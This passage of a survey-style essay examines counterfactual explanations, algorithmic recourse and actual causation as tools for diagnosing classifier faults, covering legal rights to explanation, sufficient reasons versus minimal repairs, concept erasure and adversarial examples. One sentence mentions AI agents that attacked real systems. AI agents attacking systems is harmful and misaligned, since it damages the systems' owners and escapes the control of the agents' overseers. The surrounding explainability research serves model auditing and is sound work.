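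Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that an AI system used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct inaccuracies. This should help people find faults in their own records, but it is less likely to reveal a fault in the model.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) that it does contain such a right. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy.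 The assessment company later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

The Court held that she could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

The judgment allows national courts to accept counterfactual explanations but does not oblige companies to provide them. In paragraph 62, the Court said that the Austrian court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the woman how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The formal ruling at the end of the judgment does not mention such information. The Court also said that people must be able to understand which of their data the system used. A single nearest edit would probably not meet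 this requirement, because it shows only the data it changes.

So US law requires reasons but not advice. The EU judgment requires an account of how the decision came about and allows what-ifs to make it understandable. The EU right of access still applies in December 2026, but with limits. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of abusive request for access* reports that the Court ruled in March 2026 that a company may refuse a request made solely to seek compensation.

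### What a nearest edit can still reveal

Correcting edits can reveal a model's faults, sometimes serious ones, because a nearest edit shows where the model's boundary lies. The sceptical view goes too far if it denies this. Under the distances that Wachter and colleagues use, every change makes the edit larger, so the nearest edit changes a feature only if this helps to reach the target. If it changes someone's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race.

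Wachter and colleagues demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for each of five students to get an average prediction. One Black student with an exam score of 28 would have needed to score 33.5 and be white. The edit for the other Black student also changed race, while the edits for the three white students changed only the exam score.

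Nobody can act on the advice to "be white", but it is the most informative part of the explanation for anyone looking for the fault. Ustun and colleagues' restriction would therefore remove it and leave the student with advice to get a higher exam score.

Other bad advice can be informative too. In the experiment with young adults, under the model trained on all ages, the possible changes for a 28-year-old included having one payment 60 to 89 days overdue instead of none. The method considers only changes that raise the score, so this model apparently counted a seriously late payment in the applicant's favour. A lender should not send that suggestion to an applicant, but someone checking the model would want to see it.

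An edit that omits a forbidden feature is much weaker evidence. Wachter and colleagues warn that an edit that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. The edits for white students never mentioned race, although the same network scored those students. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to work better for finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

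A forbidden feature may also influence a model without being one of its inputs. According to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve has warned that the rent and employment records lenders use can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. If rent records stand in for race, the nearest edit may be a better rent history, which looks like an ordinary reason. Lenders may also be able to manipulate the edits, as *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) argues. Even if the lender is honest, applicants who see only their own edit cannot discover that rent records stand in for race, because that requires comparing the records of different racial groups.

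## The view that an explanation must give the actual cause

On the most demanding view, a change that flips a model's output explains a mistake only if it identifies what actually caused the mistake. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, argues that research on explainable AI has overlooked the main lesson of the literature on causation, which is that a causal explanation of an outcome must give its actual causes. An actual cause is a cause of one particular event, such as the misclassification of a specific photograph, not of a general tendency.

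Suppose a model goes wrong under these conditions:

error = side view AND (blur OR glare)

Someone gives the model a photograph that was taken from the side and has both blur and glare. A view from the front would correct the output, and so would removing both the blur and the glare. Removing only the blur would not, because the glare would still be there.

### Reasons and repairs

Let v be the input, M the model and k its prediction, M(v). A set X of features guarantees the prediction if

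for every input x: if x_j = v_j for all j in X, then M(x) = k

A sufficient reason answers the question "why is the prediction k?" It is a minimal set of this kind, meaning nothing in it is redundant.

A set X of features can change the prediction if

for some input x: x_j = v_j for all j not in X, and M(x) ≠ k

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of this kind, and it answers the question "how can it be changed?" In the example, k is the error, so the contrastive explanations are the minimal repairs, which can differ in size.

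| Features | Does keeping them guarantee the error? | Does removing them correct the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Side view | No | Yes: a minimal repair |
| Blur | No | No |
| Glare | No | No |
| Side view, blur | Yes: a sufficient reason | Yes, but the side view is enough |
| Side view, glare | Yes: a sufficient reason | Yes, but the side view is enough |
| Blur, glare | No | Yes: a minimal repair |

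Lawyers often use a "but-for" test, which says that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The side view passes this test. The blur fails it because the glare would have produced the error anyway, and the glare fails it because the blur would have done the same. So according to the test, neither caused the error, although the model would have been right about a side view without blur or glare. This is called overdetermination, in which two causes are present and either would have been enough.

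A search for the smallest correcting edit would also miss the blur and the glare. It would return "side view". An overseer might then collect more photographs from the side, even though the model already handles clear side photographs.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that each sufficient reason is a minimal set of features that shares at least one feature with every minimal repair, and that the same holds with "reason" and "repair" swapped. They built on a theorem from Reiter's 1987 theory of how to diagnose faulty systems.

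To prove this, first suppose a set of features has nothing in common with some repair. We can then keep the whole set and still make the repair, so the set doesn't guarantee the error. Conversely, if a set doesn't guarantee the error, some change to the other features corrects the output, and that change contains a minimal repair that has nothing in common with the set. In the example, a set that overlaps with both {side view} and {blur, glare} must contain the side view and either the blur or the glare, which gives the two sufficient reasons in the table.

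One repair therefore reveals little about the reasons. The repair {side view} shows that the side view belongs to every sufficient reason, as the feature in a one-feature repair always does, but not whether a side view is enough for an error. The full list of repairs does show this. The blur must also appear in at least one repair on that list, since *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that a feature belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some minimal repair. Methods that return one edit per image, such as Abid and colleagues' conceptual counterfactual explanations, don't provide the full list.

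Sufficient reasons also apply to other inputs. If {side view, blur} is a sufficient reason for the error, the model will get every blurred side view wrong, and an overseer can test this.

The theorem is about changing the prediction to anything else, so for models with more than two classes it also covers edits that don't correct the error. If a model calls a dog a cat, an edit that changes the answer to "bear" is a contrastive explanation but not a correcting edit. To get a list of correcting edits that matches a list of reasons, we have to ask why the model didn't answer "dog" and treat all its other answers as a single class.

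Listing many repairs can reveal a shortcut that nobody planted. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real handwritten digits from fakes made by an image generator. For a real 6, they plotted every pixel that could flip the answer by itself. Many of these pixels were at the edge of the image, where the generator often leaves a few grey pixels and real digits rarely have any. The classifier was using this defect to spot fakes. Each repair changed a single unremarkable pixel, and the pattern was visible only when the pixels were plotted together.

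### Reasons made of concepts

Canizales and colleagues apply these definitions to concepts. They split an image classifier into an encoder, which turns the image into activations, and a head, which turns the activations into a prediction. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction no matter which other concepts they erase from the activations. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that changes the prediction when erased.

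Their concept vectors come from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. For "taxi", they average CLIP's representations of captions such as "a photo of a taxi". One linear map converts the classifier's activations into CLIP's space, and another converts them back after the erasure. Erasing a concept sets its strength to zero, so if the strength was negative, erasure adds a little of the concept.

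Canizales and colleagues compare three ways of erasing concepts. Ortho, their own method, makes the smallest change to the activations that brings the strengths of the chosen concepts to zero and leaves the other strengths unchanged. SPLiCE rewrites the activations as a mixture of a few concepts and drops the chosen ones. LEACE uses training data to find a transformation after which no linear classifier can detect the concept.

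Checking a sufficient reason exactly is not feasible. With 300 concepts, of which the candidate reason contains 10, there are 2^290 combinations of the others to erase. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that the head is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original one. They then need only one check, in which they erase everything outside the candidate set. If the prediction stays the same, it will also stay the same when fewer of those concepts are erased.

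Canizales and colleagues tested the assumption by restoring ten random concepts, one at a time, to cases where a sufficient reason held. The prediction stayed the same in 99% of checks for lakes that one network mistook for pasture, but in only 53% for rivers that another network mistook for annual crops. The researchers take the results as support for the assumption in a probabilistic sense. This is reasonable at 99%, but at 53% it is misleading to call the reasons sufficient. The contrastive explanations are better supported, because the researchers prove that the quick check identifies them correctly even if the head is not monotonic.

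They use three algorithms to find explanations. The simplest tries every concept and then every pair. Another starts from explanations already found for some images and tests them on other images that the model classified in the same way. The third, which they adapted from Ignatiev and colleagues, builds the lists of reasons and repairs together. On the side-view example, it could run as follows:

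1. Keep none of the three features. The output is right, so removing all three is a repair. Trimming this repair leaves {blur, glare}.
2. Keep the blur, which overlaps with that repair. The output is still right, so removing the side view and the glare is a repair. Trimming it leaves {side view}.
3. Keep the side view and the blur, which overlap with both repairs. The error remains, so this is a sufficient reason.
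4. Keep the side view and the glare. The error remains, so this is another.
5. Every other set that overlaps with both repairs contains one of these reasons, so the lists are complete.

Canizales and colleagues tested CLIP and two older image networks, ResNet18 and VGG19, using lists of 150 to 300 concepts. Their two datasets were RIVAL10, which has ten classes of animals and objects, and EuroSAT, which has satellite images of ten types of land. The table lists the single concepts whose erasure most often changed the prediction on misclassified images, with the share of images on which it did so. They did not use SPLiCE with VGG19 because SPLiCE often changed VGG19's prediction before they had erased anything.

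| Mistake | Ortho | SPLiCE | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks given another label (ResNet18) | Taxi, 55% | Van, 65% | Civic, 75% |
| Deer labelled "car" (VGG19) | Wild, lion, pasture and extinct, 80% each | – | Traffic, parking, van and bus, 100% each |
| Lakes labelled "pasture" (VGG19) | Sea, 100% | – | Smoke, comet, dust, ocean and sea, 100% each |

The results for trucks make sense if "civic" refers to the Honda. All three methods suggest that the network detected features of a smaller vehicle. For the deer, "traffic" and "parking" could mean that the network used the background as a shortcut, but Ortho's answers are puzzling. Removing "wild" from a picture of a deer seems unlikely to produce the answer "deer", although a contrastive explanation only has to change "car" to something else. There may have been only five of these pictures, since every share reported for them is a multiple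 of 20%.

"Comet" is harder to connect with a lake. The map between VGG19 and CLIP may be partly responsible. In one check, Canizales and colleagues mapped activations to CLIP's space and back without erasing anything, and the measured strength of "wings" rose from 0.003 to 0.33.

Their best evidence is that the same explanations apply to different images. When they split the images of one kind of mistake into two groups, the most common explanations in each group usually overlapped, and ten or fewer explanations were generally enough to cover every image. The explanations are therefore unlikely to be accidents of single images. But this doesn't show that the concepts have the right names, because a poor map could produce the same wrong name every time.

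Canizales and colleagues also tried removing concepts from the pictures. Some pictures of ships had the contrastive explanation "sea and freight", so they used an image generator to replace the sea and the freight with white. Across all the classes tested, 96% of the edited pictures kept their original label. The encoder still detected the missing concepts, apparently from the rest of the picture. So in these cases "sea" names a cause inside the network, but the network can produce the same label without water in the picture.

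### Incomplete lists

The relation between reasons and repairs is useful only if the lists are complete, and completing them can take a lot of computation. For the lakes, one combination of methods found an average of about 10,000 sufficient reasons and 665 contrastive explanations per image. Canizales and colleagues stopped each run after ten hours, and with LEACE they found almost no sufficient reasons in that time.

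Smaller models are much easier to handle. Ignatiev and colleagues listed every reason and repair for models made of many small decision trees, on six standard datasets such as loan and reoffending records. Depending on the dataset, the average case had 2 to 59 reasons and 2 to 67 repairs, and took 0.1 to 17 seconds. Finding a smallest set that overlaps with every repair is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can do it in practice. For a single decision tree, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that a program can list all the contrastive explanations efficiently, but not all the sufficient reasons.

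An incomplete list of repairs can mislead the overseer. If a search finds {side view} and stops before it reaches {blur, glare}, {side view} is the only minimal set that overlaps with every known repair. The overseer would then falsely conclude that the model gets every side view wrong.

A missing concept has the same effect, and more computing time won't help. Suppose the list contains "side view" and "blur" but not "glare". The glare then stays in the photograph, so removing the blur never makes a difference, with or without the side view. The search finds {side view} as the only repair and the only sufficient reason, so the explanation omits blur as well as glare.

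Canizales and colleagues check for gaps by erasing every concept on the list at once. If the prediction doesn't change, the list is missing something that matters. For CLIP on RIVAL10, a list of 150 concepts passed this check on at least 75% of images with each erasure method. But the explanation in the side-view example would also pass, because removing the side view corrects the output, so passing doesn't show that a list includes everything that matters.

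### Actual causes

The lists of reasons and repairs depend only on which inputs lead to which outputs. The most influential definition of an actual cause, from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, can also take account of the steps in between. It uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that give the value of each variable in terms of its causes. In the version from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

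1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a different value x' for X, and a set W of other variables, such that the outcome would not have happened if X had been x' and the variables in W had kept their actual values.
3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

Halpern illustrates the definition with a standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. The same argument doesn't work for Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock did hit the bottle. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, sum up the idea as a but-for test that holds some fact fixed.

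In the side-view example, the side view is one cause under this definition, and the blur and glare together are another. The blur alone is only part of a cause. These causes are the same sets as the minimal repairs, because the second and third conditions amount to the definition of a contrastive explanation when the features don't affect each other and nothing happens between them and the output. In this simple setting, a method that lists every minimal repair also lists every actual cause. The definition also covers particular events in which two causes are each enough, which Woodward's 1997 account left out.

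The list of minimal repairs and the list of causes can differ when the program has intermediate steps. Suppose a program checks each photograph for blur and sends blurred ones to a backup classifier, which gets side views wrong. It then checks the remaining photographs for glare and sends those with glare to the same backup. The program errs in the same cases as before, so the minimal repairs haven't changed. But our photograph went to the backup because of the blur, and the program never checked it for glare. If we hold fixed that it never made this check, removing the blur corrects the output. The blur is therefore a cause by itself, like Suzy's throw, and the glare is not a cause. To find this out, an overseer would need a record of what the program did.

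Beckers describes a hiring process in which the difference matters more. Two interviewers must both approve a candidate. The first rejects everyone who is religious, and the second rejects everyone who isn't. Changing a candidate's religious status never gets them hired, so a search for a correcting edit would not return it. Yet religious status causes every rejection. If we hold fixed that the second interviewer had no objection to a religious candidate, that candidate would have received an offer had they not been religious.

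### Causes as guides to action

Beckers defines actual causes somewhat differently, because he wants explanations to help people decide what to do. A sufficient explanation gives conditions that guarantee an outcome and lists the other variables that nobody may interfere with. It is good if nothing in it is redundant. A part of a good sufficient explanation is an actual cause if replacing it with some alternative value would not give an explanation at least as economical.

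One of his examples is a fire that sets off the sprinklers, which put it out and save the building. If the sprinklers work, the fire guarantees that the building doesn't burn down. But having no fire would guarantee this too, without relying on the sprinklers. So the fire is not an actual cause of the building's survival.

In another example, a bank approves anyone whose income plus five times their savings is more than $225,000. An applicant has an income of $250,000 and savings of $125,000. The bank would have approved the applicant even with a lower income, because the savings are enough, so income fails the but-for test. But the income is also enough by itself, and an income of $200,000 would not have been. On Beckers's definition, earning $250,000 rather than $200,000 is an actual cause of the approval. Knowing this is useful to an applicant who is thinking of changing jobs and spending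 the savings.

Beckers proves that if the features don't affect each other, every part of a good sufficient explanation is an actual cause. Blur is therefore a cause by itself under his definition, but only part of a cause under Halpern's.

Disagreements about what counts as an actual cause are common. Halpern and Pearl published their definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005 after a counterexample. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern reported another "serious defect" and repaired it by adding assumptions about what normally happens. He changed the definition again in 2015 and wrote in the same paper that he knew of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. Halpern and Pass have since extended the definition beyond causal models, partly to allow for backtracking counterfactuals, which change the earlier conditions that led to an event.

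Whether blur is a cause or part of one makes little difference to an overseer repairing a model, who should test it on blurred side views either way. The distinction matters more when somebody has to assign responsibility. In the hiring example, the but-for test would clear an interviewer who rejects people for their religion.

### What made the model liable to err

The causes discussed so far have mostly been features of a photograph or an applicant. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, calls causes like these triggering causes and distinguishes them from structuring causes, which make a trigger have the effect it does. Moving a mouse triggers the movement of a cursor, but the hardware and programming are the reason it has this effect.

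In the side-view example, the view, the blur and the glare trigger the error. The structuring cause could be a training set in which every side view was clear. A diagnosis should name that fault, which isn't a feature of the photograph.

Even complete lists of reasons and repairs can fail to identify the fault. In the zebra model, raising either concept to its maximum corrects the output. Full stripes give 2 + 1.2 − 3 = +0.2, and full savanna gives 1 + 3 − 3 = +1. The minimal repairs are therefore {stripes} and {savanna}, and the only sufficient reason is the two together. If the weights are swapped, so that stripes count for 3 and savanna for 2, the photograph scores 1.5 + 0.8 − 3 = −0.7, and raising either concept to its maximum still corrects it. Both models have the same lists, although the first relies mainly on the background and the second mainly on the animal.

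Halpern and Pearl's definition can handle structuring causes if we include the training set as a variable. We can then ask whether the model would have made the error if its training pictures had included blurred side views. To answer this, we need a second model with different training, such as Abid and colleagues' control model or the credit model that Ustun and colleagues trained without young adults. Editing the photograph cannot answer it. Anthropic faced the same kind of question when it looked for a training cause after its AI agents attacked real systems.

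Training a second model takes little compute for a small classifier. A large one can take a great deal, and the new model may differ from the old one in other ways that also affect the error. An overseer usually most needs to know the structuring cause, but it is much harder to test than a correcting edit.

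## Whether the edit follows real causes and effects

If a program predicts storms from a barometer reading, turning the needle by hand changes the forecast but not the weather. "Causal" can describe how a model computes its output or how things happen in the world, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. Any change to an input that changes the output is causal in the first sense, whether or not it respects causes and effects in the world.

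Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use separate variables for a feature's true value in the world and the value entered into the model. The two values normally match. To test how the model would respond to a different input, we change only the entered value, so we don't need to know how the features affect each other in the world.

Mixing up the two meanings can make an unused feature look important. Janzing and colleagues describe a model with two features, each 0 or 1, which are always equal in the data. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. We can divide the credit for that 0.5 using the output we would expect if we knew only some of the features. Knowing the second feature reveals the first, so each gets 0.25. If we instead set the second feature ourselves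 and let the first vary as usual, this doesn't affect the output, so the second feature gets no credit.

The opposite mistake is to treat a cause of the model's output as a cause in the world. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) includes this mistake in its classification of the field's problems. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) points out that counterfactual explanations reflect correlations in the training data, which may not match the processes that produced the data. People who follow such an explanation may therefore change things that don't affect the outcome they care about.

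### A raise and the savings that follow

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show what happens to advice when it ignores causes in the world. Their bank has much the same rule as the one in Beckers's example, and approves anyone for whom

salary + 5·savings

reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 scores 200,000, which is 25,000 short. If we treat the two features as independent, the applicant needs either $25,000 more salary or $5,000 more savings, and the nearest edit is the extra savings.

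But in this example people save 30% of their salary:

savings = 0.3·salary + u

Here u stands for everything else that affects a person's savings. For this applicant it is 25,000 − 22,500 = $2,500. A raise of $10,000 would bring the savings to 0.3·85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000, and the score would be just high enough.

| Change | Salary | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $75,000 | $25,000 | 200,000 |
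| Save $5,000 more | $75,000 | $30,000 | 225,000 |
| Earn $25,000 more, with savings held fixed | $100,000 | $25,000 | 225,000 |
| Earn $10,000 more, and let savings follow | $85,000 | $28,000 | 225,000 |

Each extra dollar of salary adds 1 point directly and 1.5 points through savings. Karimi and colleagues measure the effort an action takes by how far the person has to move a feature, relative to that feature's range. By this measure, the $10,000 raise takes about half as much effort as the extra $5,000 of savings, because the savings that come from the raise require no separate effort.

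Their method, recourse through minimal interventions, looks for the actions A with

the smallest cost(A; x), such that h(x') ≠ h(x), where x' = F_A(F⁻¹(x))

Here h is the lender's model and F is the set of equations that produce a person's features from background conditions such as u. We first use F⁻¹ to calculate the background conditions from the person's features, as we did to get u = 2,500. We then replace the equation for each feature the person acts on, and use the remaining equations to calculate the new values of the other features.

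Karimi and colleagues prove that following the resulting advice never takes more effort than carrying out the nearest edit. They also prove that carrying out the nearest edit is guaranteed to produce the edited case only if the changed features don't affect any others. Otherwise the edit may fail altogether. In another of their examples, a farming team moves its rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield at higher altitude. Every 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by about 1°C, so the predicted yield may not improve.

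They also tried the method on German credit records. For one 32-year-old man, the nearest edit was to wait six years. The minimal intervention was to wait one year and ask to borrow $800 less, which they counted as 42% less effort. Across 50 people, the nearest edit took on average 39% more effort than the minimal intervention with one lending model and 65% more with another.

This is better advice, but it doesn't improve the diagnosis. The equation for savings describes how applicants behave, and the lender's rule is the same whichever advice the applicant gets. If a weight of 5 on savings is a mistake, neither the $10,000 raise nor the $5,000 of savings reveals it.

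### What data cannot settle

The salary calculation relies on knowing the exact equation for savings. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that, if an action affects other features, we can't in general guarantee that it will work unless we know the true equations. More data, even from randomised experiments, doesn't solve this.

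Their proof uses two imaginary worlds. In both, each person has a hidden number u, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to K. When a person meets certain conditions, one of their features equals u in the first world and K − u in the second. K − u is spread just as evenly as u, so observations and experiments give the same results in both worlds. Suppose someone doesn't yet meet those conditions, but their other features reveal that u is 0. If they act to meet the conditions, the feature becomes 0 in the first world and K in the second. A lender that wants a high value would approve them only in the second.

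Advice can still work well without a guarantee. The researchers simulated loan applicants with seven features and assumed that an adviser knew which features affect which, but not the equations. When the adviser fitted straight lines to the data and the lender used a simple linear model, the advice worked for only 19% of people. With two other lending models, it worked for 80% and 94%. An adviser who averaged over many possible equations and left a safety margin gave advice that worked for everyone. With the linear lending model, this advice required changes about 14% larger than advice based on the true equations.

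### Two ways to imagine higher savings

There are two ways to imagine what would have been different if the applicant had had $30,000 in savings. An interventional counterfactual sets the savings to $30,000 directly, as if someone had paid money into the account. The salary is still $75,000, and the score is 225,000. A backtracking counterfactual keeps the equation for savings and changes the earlier conditions to ones that would have led to $30,000.

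von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, give the general formal definition. If F is the set of equations and u now stands for all the background conditions, the difference is

interventional: (F, u) becomes (F*, u)

backtracking: (F, u) becomes (F, u*)

where F* is F with the equation for savings replaced, and u* is a set of background conditions that yields the supposed fact.

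Many different u* do this. The applicant might have had the same salary and $5,000 more from other sources, or a salary of $91,667 and nothing more from other sources, or something in between. We therefore need a measure of how close u* is to u. One choice is to minimise

sum over background conditions i of (u*_i − u_i)² / σ_i²

where σ_i is how much condition i usually varies. In the population that Karimi and colleagues simulate for the salary example, salaries have a standard deviation of about $31,600, while the other influences on savings have one of $2,500. With these figures, the closest u* has a salary about $15,600 higher and about $300 more from other sources. So if this applicant had had $30,000 in savings, it would most likely have been because of a better salary, and the score would have been about 240,600.

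### Backtracking as diagnosis

Backtracking means reasoning from a result to the conditions that probably led to it, as a doctor or mechanic does. Von Kügelgen and colleagues accept that advice to applicants needs interventional counterfactuals, because applicants act on the world and experience the effects. For contesting, understanding or diagnosing an output, they argue that backtracking is a promising alternative. It requires less causal knowledge, since it depends only on which features result from which background conditions, and it stays closer to cases that occur in the data. Wachter and colleagues' search is neither interventional nor backtracking, because it holds the unedited features fixed without adjusting their causes or effects.

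Backtracking requires less causal knowledge, but it can't always show which feature someone should act on. If two features always have the same value, backtracking gives the same answers whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or a shared condition causes both.

A bigger problem arises when the output is a mistake, because von Kügelgen and colleagues' proposal treats the model as one of the laws that stay fixed. On their proposal, an input x explains why the model answered y and not y* if a different input x* would most likely have been the input had the answer been y*. If the zebra model had answered "zebra", the photograph would probably have had more savanna, stronger stripes or both, but this doesn't show that the weight on savanna is wrong. As with Halpern and Pearl's definition, backtracking can identify the fault only if we include the training set, here as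 one of the background conditions.

*Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to images. Its method, DeepBC, trains a separate generative network for each variable. Each network computes the variable's value from its causes and some hidden numbers, and can run approximately in reverse to recover those numbers. DeepBC then searches for the hidden numbers closest to the recovered ones that would make the supposed fact true, and runs the networks forwards to get the new image.

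DeepBC was tested on handwritten digits in which thicker strokes are also brighter. When asked for a brighter digit, it also made the digit thicker, while the interventional method produced bright, thin digits unlike any in the data. Another test used a photograph of an elderly woman and asked what would have been different if she had had a beard. DeepBC made the person male, left the age unchanged and increased the baldness, because gender and age affect baldness in the assumed causal graph. A method without a causal model left the baldness unchanged.

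The results depend on whether the causal graph is correct. When Kladny and colleagues reversed the arrow between thickness and brightness, the brightness of a thickened digit varied with their choice of distance, though it should not have.

DeepBC is also designed to explain the true features rather than a classifier's predictions. Kladny and colleagues see this as an advantage, and it is one for studying faces. But we can't learn what a beard classifier relied on from how beards, age and baldness are related in people. To find that out, we have to add the classifier as the last equation, which turns DeepBC into a form of ordinary counterfactual explanation.

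### Passing the test without changing the truth

Even advice that accounts for how features affect each other can ignore the outcome the model is supposed to predict. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, imagine a hospital that uses a model to predict which visitors have Covid. An infected visitor could take cough drops and be let in while still infected. König and colleagues call a better prediction "acceptance" and a better true state "improvement".

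They look for the action a with

the smallest cost(a; x), such that P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x) ≥ γ

Y is the true state, with 1 meaning the good outcome, and γ is the required confidence, such as 0.95. The condition doesn't involve the model's prediction, so cough drops can't satisfy it, but a vaccination might. If the model's scores remain accurate on average after people act, a 95% chance of improvement also gives at least a 90% chance of acceptance by a model with a threshold of 0.5.

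In one of König and colleagues' simulations, an employer's model predicts programmers' skill from features that include their degree and their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Counterfactual explanations and Karimi and colleagues' causal recourse both suggested only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding commits (saved changes to code). These changes got applicants accepted, but the applicants remained unqualified. König and colleagues' method suggested getting a degree or more experience, which takes more effort. In all three simulations where gaming the model was possible and worthwhile, the two older approaches had improvement rates close to zero.

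The advice to game the model was also fragile, because other models with similar accuracy, trained on the same data, were unlikely to accept the people who followed it. This is bad for applicants, but it may help someone checking the model, since an edit that works on one model and fails on similarly accurate ones probably reveals something peculiar to that model.

### When the model should change

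Recourse assumes that the person should change, but when the model makes a mistake, the model should change instead. Suppose the hospital turns away a healthy visitor who is coughing because of an allergy. The visitor has no infection to get rid of. "You would have got in without the cough" would be bad advice for an infected visitor, but here it correctly shows what the model responded to. An overseer should therefore look for the edits that good recourse avoids, which change the prediction without changing the true answer.

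König and colleagues similarly distinguish recourse from contesting a decision, which requires an explanation that reflects how the model reached it. In an earlier paper, *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021), they imagine an insurer whose model rates minivans as low risk because defensive drivers tend to own them. Buying a minivan doesn't make anyone a safer driver, so the insurer shouldn't recommend it. But they think auditors should have full access to the model, which would include its reliance on minivans.

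Finding such an edit still doesn't prove that the model is faulty. A cough is good evidence of infection, even though it is an effect and not a cause. A model that makes the best possible use of coughs will sometimes turn away people with allergies, and relying on coughs less could make it wrong more often. König and colleagues also describe someone refused entry to an event because the model associates their country of origin with Covid, through the type of vaccine people there received. Editing the country, like editing the cough, changes the prediction without changing whether the person is infected.

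Coughs and country are correlated with infection for different reasons. Infection causes coughs, whereas the country is only a stand-in for the vaccine, so the model will misjudge anyone from that country who had a different vaccine. Diagnosing the model's error therefore requires causal knowledge of both the model and the world. An edit can show that the model relies on the country, but we need knowledge of the world to judge that it shouldn't.

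*FADO* (2026) proposes a method for finding candidates in tables of data. The method estimates how much the true outcome would change if someone manipulated each feature, and compares this with how much the feature contributes to a model's predictions. A large difference may mean that a non-causal association is driving the predictions. This is a useful screen, but it would probably flag the cough as well as the country. It would also flag stripes in the zebra example, since painting stripes on a horse doesn't make it a zebra.

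### Adding snow to a photograph

The same distinctions apply to concept edits. Someone who adds snow to a photograph's activations usually wants all the other concepts to stay as they are. Real snow brings other things with it, such as glare. Suppose a model answers "dog" whenever

z = 2·snow − 1.5·glare − 1

is above 0, and that in real photographs glare = 0.8·snow. The model fails to recognise a dog on bare ground.

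| Change | Snow | Glare | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Add snow to the activations, with glare held fixed | 1 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Photograph the same dog in snow | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The concept edit corrects the output and accurately shows that the model counts snow as evidence of a dog. But an overseer would be wrong to conclude that the model would recognise this dog in a snowy field. Holding glare fixed is the right way to find out how the model uses snow, but to predict its errors on real photographs, we have to let glare change with the snow.

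Testing the model on existing snowy photographs is closer to backtracking. If this had been a snowy photograph, someone would probably have taken it in another place and season, and the dog might have been a husky. A difference in accuracy between snowy and snowless pictures could therefore come from the snow, the place, the season or the breed. The two kinds of evidence agree for Abid and colleagues' dogs-with-snow model, since the search usually ranked snow near the top and accuracy was far higher on pictures with snow. Together, these results are stronger evidence than either alone, because the edit leaves out whatever accompanies snow and the photographs include it.

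This assumes that the concept vector contains only snow. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain that if two concepts, such as the sentiment and the topic of a text, always change together in the data, a method that learns concepts from those changes can't separate them.

If every snowy picture used to learn the vector also had glare, the vector would probably add both. An edit labelled "add snow" would then give −0.2 instead of +1.0, and the overseer might conclude that snow matters much less to the model than it does. Separating the two would require pictures of snow without glare, such as snow at dusk.

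## Whether the edited case must be realistic

A photograph of snow without glare is unusual but possible. Some edits that correct the model's output produce much stranger cases, such as a photograph with speckle too faint to see, or activations that no photograph would cause. Requiring edits to be realistic rules out some misleading explanations, but it can also hide the fault.

### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

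An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that a search like Wachter and colleagues', which weighs the size of an edit against how far the model's output is from a target, can produce both adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations. The search works the same way whether an attacker sets the target to a wrong answer or a rejected applicant sets it to approval.

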